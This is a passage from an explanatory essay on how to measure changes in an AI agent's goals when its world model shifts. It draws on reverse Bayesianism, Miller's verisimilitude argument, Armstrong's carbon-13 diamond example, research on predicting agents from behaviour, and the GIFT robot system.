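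Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who expect to make discoveries. Such people assign a probability to finding unknown consequences and a utility to those consequences, even though they can't describe them and the consequences may not exist. This lets them plan for surprises. But under the averaging rule, the utility of "something unknown" constrains only the average utility of the eventual discoveries, just as the value of rain constrains only the average value of warm and cold rain.

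### Discoveries that are also evidence

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. A new possibility can be evidence about old ones, and it should then change their relative probabilities.

One of their counterexamples comes from physics. Before Einstein, physicists could ask whether everyone would measure the same speed of light however fast they were moving, but they had never considered special relativity. Suppose they gave a constant speed a probability of 20% and a varying speed 80%. They then learn of relativity, which implies a constant speed, and give the theory a probability of 50%. The older theories share the other 50% in the old proportions, so a constant speed now has a probability of 50% + 10% = 60% and a varying speed 40%. The ratio of constant to varying has changed from 1:4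 to 3:2.

In another example, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and suspects an affair. Another friend points out that the two may be planning a surprise party. This possibility makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, although the person has learned nothing new about what happened that evening.

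Both examples add possibilities, but reverse Bayesianism can also fail when a discovery only divides existing ones. Someone going to a cinema knows that the film will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy, then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy language, which they associate with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. With invented numbers, suppose the two genres were equally likely before. If the film has an 80% chance of being easy, and 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

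The value of a coarse proposition can change while the person's wants stay the same. If a thriller is worth 8 and a comedy 4, the film's expected value was 6 and is now 6.48. Someone who compared only the value of "going to the cinema" before and after would record a change of preference, although only the person's belief about the owner's choice of film has changed.

### Can the rule be saved?

Several philosophers, including Richard Bradley, defend reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson answer three replies that defenders might make. One is that a proposition about the speed of light is no longer the same proposition once relativity is among the possibilities, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. It would also make the rule much less useful, since almost any discovery could change what the old propositions mean.

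The cinema-goer had never thought of language as something that could make a film easy or difficult, and without that link they could not have concluded that they should expect a thriller. This rules out another reply, that they already knew enough to expect one and have merely corrected careless reasoning.

A more serious reply divides each example into two steps: the person first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then learns something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens to prompt the second step. The reply could also explain away any change in the ratios, so a defender who relies on it no longer has a rule that restricts what people should finally believe.

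The counterexamples are less of a problem for the original economic model. Its states are complete and mutually exclusive, so a newly added state is never another way for an old state to be true. In the physics example, by contrast, relativity is a new way for the speed of light to be constant. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible within such limits, and Bradley stated it for new possibilities that are inconsistent with the old ones.

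They also consider a weaker principle, *Awareness Rigidity*:

P₁(A | T*) = P₀(A),

where T* is the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true. The physicists satisfy it, because among the older theories a constant speed still has a probability of 20%. The cinema-goer does not. Dividing the old possibilities adds none, so T* is certain and the principle requires every old probability to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject it for refinements, and leave open whether a rational person could violate it when possibilities are added.

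The remaining rule is that the ratios between old probabilities should stay the same when a discovery is irrelevant to the comparison. Someone has to judge whether it is irrelevant, since the old probabilities don't cover the new possibility and so can't be used to determine this. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original economic model by allowing the discovery of a new consequence to rule out states that previously seemed possible. Among philosophers, Anna Mahtani criticised reverse Bayesianism in 2021 and Chloé de Canson defended it in 2024.

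### Revising utilities as well

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2016) notes that Karni and Vierø allow new outcomes but hold fixed how finely outcomes are described. Dietrich's model lets both states and outcomes split, merge, appear or disappear. Six axioms, based on Savage's, lead to three rules. Events that the change doesn't affect keep their relative probabilities. Some events, such as the results of coin tosses, keep the same probability whenever the person is aware of them. Outcomes that the change doesn't affect keep their utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit.

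This last rule preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between old outcomes. For example, someone who scores outcomes only by rank gives four outcomes, from worst to best, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the second splits into two outcomes of adjacent rank, the scores of the other three change from 1, 3 and 4 to 1, 4 and 5. The lower gap between these three was twice the upper gap and is now three times the upper gap, which breaks the rule. Comparing gaps can reveal a change in old preferences without anyone having to decide what the new outcomes are worth.

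However, the utility rule covers only unaffected outcomes, so it doesn't constrain the parts of an outcome that splits. Dietrich's axioms even allow a person to value a merged outcome more than either outcome it contains. In the rain example, "rain" could be worth 5 before the split, with warm rain worth 3 and cold rain 4 afterward. To exclude such cases, Dietrich defines a stricter, "classical" kind of agent, for whom a merged outcome is worth the weighted average of its parts. This agent must evaluate coarse outcomes as if it were aware of the finer ones. Dietrich questions how plausible this is, since someone who could do so should also have been able to think of the finer outcomes.

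The probabilities used as weights raise a similar doubt. Someone might think war between two countries is likely when they treat it as a single scenario. After considering each country's possible attack separately, they may find both implausible. Dietrich's general rules permit this change, but his classical agent must give the same event the same probability under both descriptions.

The requirement that warm and cold rain average 5 is therefore reasonable for someone who had the distinction in mind, or could have had it, when they valued rain. For someone who had never thought of it, 5 may have been the value of the kind of rain they imagined. If they had always pictured warm rain, they could keep warm rain at 5, decide that cold rain is worth 1, and conclude that rain in general had always been worth 3. A measure that treated 5 as fixed would count this correction as a departure from their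 goal.

Consistency alone can't determine which description is right. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) regards Bayesian theory as essentially correct for people who are aware of every relevant possibility and can judge its probability and value precisely, but he denies that rationality requires such awareness. He thinks principles of rationality limit which combinations of beliefs and values a person may hold, while the person decides what any particular thing is worth.

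## Can a measure of goal change be independent of the representation?

If an old goal doesn't determine the value of a new possibility, any formula that gives that possibility a value must add something to the goal. Armstrong makes this point with a variant of the diamond example.

Suppose an agent has learned from labelled examples that diamonds of carbon-12 are good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. It then encounters carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12 and value it in diamond form, or treat it like the other elements and never value it. Both rules fit every example, so the agent has no fact about carbon-13's value to preserve. Armstrong concludes that the problem has no solution, and that any method that seems to solve it relies on a hidden assumption.

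Measuring goal change has the same gap. If the agent starts making diamonds from carbon-13, whether it has kept its goal depends on the translation map. The same was true of the agent that regulates helium by heat flow.

The argument holds only if the goal is defined entirely by examples. The written definition on Arbital requires only carbon atoms with the right bonds, and chemists classify atoms by their number of protons, so carbon-13 would qualify. But using the chemists' classification is also an assumption about what the designer wanted, and a designer who cared about isotopic purity would reject it.

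Armstrong thinks the example misleads people because it is so simple. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, or to earn money for a company, the larger goal indicates whether carbon-13 is acceptable. An agent that also loves beauty has some reason to accept carbon-13, and one obsessed with purity has some reason to exclude it. In each case the decision depends on other values, so Armstrong doesn't expect a purely formal answer.

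### Keeping the old model

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and ethics, gave a related account of human values in 2012. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model describes the house in terms of everyday objects, until a prankster replaces it with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. The new model doesn't supply one, so the robot crashes.

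People who collect coins keep doing so after they learn particle physics. In Dai's account, our everyday models contain ourselves, other people and ordinary matter as basic items, and treat a person's pain almost as a label attached to that person. We keep this model and our old values, and use the new physics only for particular predictions, rather than translating our values into statements about particles.

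A measure of goal change would give a score of zero to someone who still uses both their values and the model those values refer to. But this person has only postponed deciding which patterns of particles count as pain. Dai doubts that people can keep doing this if minds become easy to copy or merge. One reader gave the example that someone who wants everybody's views to count equally would have to decide whether each of a million copies gets a vote.

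Another reader replied that the brain already supplies the translation φ by turning the state of the world into a mental model, which our values then turn into a judgement. Dai objected that φ must accept every possible state of the world, and couldn't see what process would do that. For example, a brain produces no mental model of a world in which it doesn't exist. The reader thought the real difficulty comes later, when people understand in detail how they make judgements and want to change some of them.

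### Miller's weather argument

Philosophers of science met a similar problem when they tried to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. One method counts the theory's errors. David Miller objected in 1974 that the count depends on the language used to state the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his objection the most powerful and influential argument against measures of this kind.

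Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A says it is cold, dry and still, and theory B says it is cold, rainy and windy. A makes three errors and B makes one, so B seems closer to the truth.

We can keep the word "hot" and introduce two new words. Weather is *Minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and *Arizonan* if it is both hot and windy or neither.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
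|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Theory A | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Theory B | no | yes | yes | no | no |

If we describe the weather as hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, theory A is wrong only about heat, while theory B is wrong about everything. Both theories make the same predictions as before, but their ranking by accuracy has reversed.

Logic gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. The new words seem artificial to us because we define them using the old ones, but someone who grew up with the new words would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and find our word artificial.

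### How far the argument applies to goals

Miller's argument is about theories and the truth. It applies only by analogy to the number of features on which two goals differ, and the analogy holds for some measures but not for others.

When a goal is only a list of desired features, the representation can affect what the agent does as well as how we score it. Suppose an agent that controls the weather wants it hot, rainy and windy, but can only produce weather A or weather B. If it picks the option with the fewest wrong features, it produces B with one vocabulary for describing the weather and A with another.

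Distances between lists of value scores have the same weakness. Suppose one training run changes an AI system's scores on two values by (1, 0), and another changes them by (1, −1). The Euclidean lengths of these changes are 1 and 1.41. If a researcher instead records the first value and the sum of the two, the same changes become (1, 1) and (1, 0), with lengths 1.41 and 1. The distance over Schwartz's ten values would change in the same way if someone chose different axes.

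The analogy fails once a utility function gives every state a number. If the agent gets one point each for heat, rain and wind, A is worth 0 and B is worth 2. In the new vocabulary, the point for rain becomes a point for weather that is hot if and only if it is Minnesotan. The formula is clumsier, but A and B are still worth 0 and 2. Regret and the policy ordering depend only on these numbers and on what the agent's actions do, so no one-to-one relabelling changes them.

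A measure can therefore be independent of the labels. This doesn't help with carbon-13, where the new model has states that the old one didn't distinguish.

### Can anything single out the right features?

One reply to Miller is that only some features mark real divisions in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a feature's role in causal relations might be evidence that it does. Frequencies can also give a reason to prefer one set of features. Suppose it is hot half the time, and it rains 10% of the time whether or not it is hot. Then hot weather is Minnesotan 10% of the time and cold weather 90% of the time, so "hot" and "rainy" are independent but "hot" and "Minnesotan" are not. But if heat, rain and wind are independent and each occurs half the time, then "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are independent too, and the frequencies give no reason to prefer either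 set.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong told Filan about a similar use of data. An image classifier is trained on pictures that show either a 0 above another 0 or a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but hundreds of smaller ones, such as the upper left curve of a 0, predict the label just as well. If the classifier is then given unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1, it can detect that the top and bottom digits vary independently. Pictures with the left and right halves of digits swapped would point to different features.

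New data can show which features vary separately, but not which of them someone cares about. For example, a grandmother's ring and a perfect copy behave alike in every experiment, but her family may care a great deal about which one they have.

Another reply, from the philosopher Pavel Tichý, is that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities. The truth and theory B are neighbours in the first vocabulary, differing in one feature, but are at opposite corners of the space in the second. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, at least one of the translations is wrong. This removes the contradiction, but it would make goals in different representations impossible to compare.

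Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, defends Tichý by comparing vocabularies to units of length. Two people who measure a distance in metres and yards must convert to one unit before they compare results, and it would be absurd to demand the same number in both. He argues that we should likewise choose one set of concepts before we count errors. But converting metres to yards multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it never changes which of two objects is further away. Changing the weather vocabulary does reverse the order, so the choice of concepts needs a justification that the choice of a unit doesn't.

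### What past behaviour reveals

An observer might try to avoid choosing features by studying what the agent has done. Bellot, Richens and Everitt worked out how much this reveals about an agent's preferences in a new environment in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training. The observer sees the decisions, their effects and the resulting utility, which lies between 0 and 1. The *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference between the utilities the agent expects from them, so it lies between −1 and 1.

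Suppose the agent learns that the mechanisms behind some variables have changed, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour then provides no information about the preference gap. For any two decisions, in either order, the agent could have a model that fits all the data and gives a gap as low as −1, so the observer can't rule out any decision.

Knowing more about the change restores some constraint. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure. For those patients, the first treatment always works and the second works half the time. The AI must then treat people who take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level.

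The drug makes no difference to the 40% who had that level anyway, so the old results still hold for them. For the other 60%, the AI's model could predict anything, so the AI may expect the first treatment to work for 40% to 100% of all patients and the second for 20% to 80%. The preference gap lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer still can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. If more than two-thirds of patients had that level naturally, and each treatment's success rate among them was unchanged, the AI would have to prefer the first treatment.

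Observing the agent in several environments, knowing which variables affect which, or having data about the patients in the new setting can narrow the range further. The observer must also know something about the utility the agent is actually pursuing. Suppose the AI has its own concept of health, which agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. The gap can then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing connects the AI's concept to the recorded measure, the range is again −1 to 1.

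These are worst cases, because the bounds include every model that fits the data, however improbable. They are also optimistic in one respect, because the agent and the observer use the same variables before and after the change, and only the mechanisms differ. In an ontology shift, someone would also have to match the variables.

### Comparing choices instead of features

Someone who accepts Miller's argument can compare what two objectives would lead an agent to do instead of counting features. STARC distances are a strong candidate for this comparison because their bounds on regret determine them up to constant factors. But in the earlier example, splitting one worthless egg into ten kinds lowered the STARC distance and left the worst regret unchanged, so worst regret is less sensitive to how finely a model divides its options.

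The regret does depend on which options are available. Suppose an agent can make carbon-12 diamond, carbon-13 diamond or graphite. One reading of its goal values these at 1, 1 and 0, and the other at 1, 0 and 0. If no carbon-13 is available, the two readings rank the remaining options alike and the regret is zero. If carbon-13 is available, an agent that follows the first reading may make carbon-13 diamonds, which are worthless under the second. An agent that follows the second reading makes only carbon-12 diamonds and loses nothing under either.

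This approach therefore requires a list of available policies and a model of their effects. It also requires both objectives to be functions of the same states, so someone must already have chosen φ. Comparing choices can then show how much the difference between the two readings of "diamond" matters, but not which reading is the original goal.

### Measuring only what is sure to translate

A researcher could apply the measure only to concepts that are guaranteed to survive. In the theory of natural latents, these are the redundant ones. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a successful translation more directly. Let λ(ξ) be the list of numbers that one ontology assigns to its features in a course of events ξ, and let λ̂(ξ) be the list that another ontology assigns. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear map Ψ such that

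Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ.

If the old objective is a weighted sum of the old features, w·λ(ξ), an agent with the new ontology can compute it exactly as w·Ψ(λ̂(ξ)), where Ψ translates the new features into the old ones.

A coarsening rules out such a translation. Requiring the translation to be linear also makes the result depend on the choice of representation again. In the weather example, the two vocabularies express the same facts, but there is no linear translation between them if 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Weather that is not hot, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan is then (0, 0, 0). Every linear map sends this to (0, 0, 0), which means cold, dry and still in the old vocabulary, but this weather is actually cold, rainy and windy. A linear translation would exist if both ontologies instead had a separate feature for each of the eight kinds of weather.

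Such guarantees also require both models to describe either a common set of events or observations on which they agree. Carbon-13 diamonds could be among those events, but only if the old features have a value for them. This approach gives no score to any part of a goal that lacks a guarantee, and that part may be the most likely to change.

### Preferences about how values should extend

Armstrong proposes working out how we would want an agent to handle a change of ontology, and building that in. The measure would then compare the agent's new objective with the extension of its old objective that its designer would approve.

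*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) is a working system of this kind for robots. A person shows the robot how to pack a paintbrush, and the robot learns a reward function from the demonstrations. Later the robot encounters molding clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. A method based on appearance matches the scrubber with the paintbrush, and one based on words matches the toothbrush with it. GIFT first uses a language model to infer what the person was trying to do, by contrasting the demonstrations with behaviour the person didn't prefer. If the inferred intent is "pack art supplies", GIFT matches the clay with the paintbrush and applies the old reward function as if the clay were the paintbrush. This is a pullback whose φ depends on the person's intent.

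In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT chose between pairs of behaviours and matched states more accurately than methods based on appearance or wording. It also worked on a physical robot arm. However, the map depends on the intent. Under "set aside painting supplies", an easel counts but molding clay doesn't. A paintbrush fits both intents, so a demonstration with only a paintbrush can't distinguish them. The contrast with other behaviour may help, and the language model's common sense does help, but it includes assumptions about which things are alike.

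The discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* has an example in which no general rule about similarity seems to be enough. Surgery turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to its molecules. Its organs all work, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to its owner. A system would apparently have to know what people value about dogs to tell that mirroring the dog is dangerous and moving it across the room is not. The original post aimed to prove that no system could extend concepts safely without such knowledge, but it acknowledges that it didn't succeed.

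People may also have no preference about how to extend a value. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes most examples for having a fairly obvious resolution, and describes one where the writer doesn't know what resolution to want. Where preferences exist, they can conflict with what people originally meant. Armstrong regards votes for women as a successful extension of "all men are created equal", even though it contradicts what the people who wrote those words intended. A measure based on their intentions would record a large change, while one based on the principle might record almost none.

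An agent's preferences about how its concepts should extend to a new ontology are themselves values expressed in some ontology. Armstrong told Filan that we want concepts to extend well, but that "well" is a judgement based on our values and has to be extended too. An agent that judged itself by its latest preferences could approve of any change it had made. The measure therefore has to use the preferences from before the shift, and someone has to translate them into the new ontology.

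### Reporting a range

If several translations remain possible, a researcher can report the results for all of them. Carbon-12 diamond then has a utility of 1, and carbon-13 diamond a utility from 0 to 1. As in the rain example, the range is likely to be widest for cases that were rare under the old model.

The width of the range depends on which translations the researcher allows. Filan gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. Everything this person has done fits that goal, but it also fits wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. If the researcher allows such readings, every goal has the widest possible range.

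Armstrong would ignore the second reading unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to a reversal. He compares it to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about which changes are relevant. Someone who had always used Goodman's vocabulary would think "green" was the word that switched, just as "rainy" seems artificial to a speaker who starts with "Minnesotan".

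The agent also has to act while the range of candidate values is unresolved. Armstrong suggests combining the values conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose an agent divides a budget of 1 between two readings, so that their values are x and 1 − x. The sum log x + log(1 − x) is highest at x = ½, so each reading gets half. Doubling either value only adds a constant to the sum, so the split doesn't depend on the units of either scale. It does depend on their zero points. If someone adds 1 to the second scale, the sum becomes log x + log(2 − x), which is highest at x = 1, and the agent gives the whole budget to the first reading.

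Armstrong calls this combination a placeholder rather than a complete method. It doesn't work when one reading is the reverse of the other, as with the bank balance, because every gain for one is a loss for the other.

A reader in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* proposed letting the system answer "ambiguous" and plan only for outcomes that clearly count. This works only if the system can recognise ambiguous cases and can achieve an outcome that clearly counts. An agent with plenty of carbon-12 can avoid using carbon-13, but one with only carbon-13 has to decide whether carbon-13 counts, ask someone or stop making diamonds.
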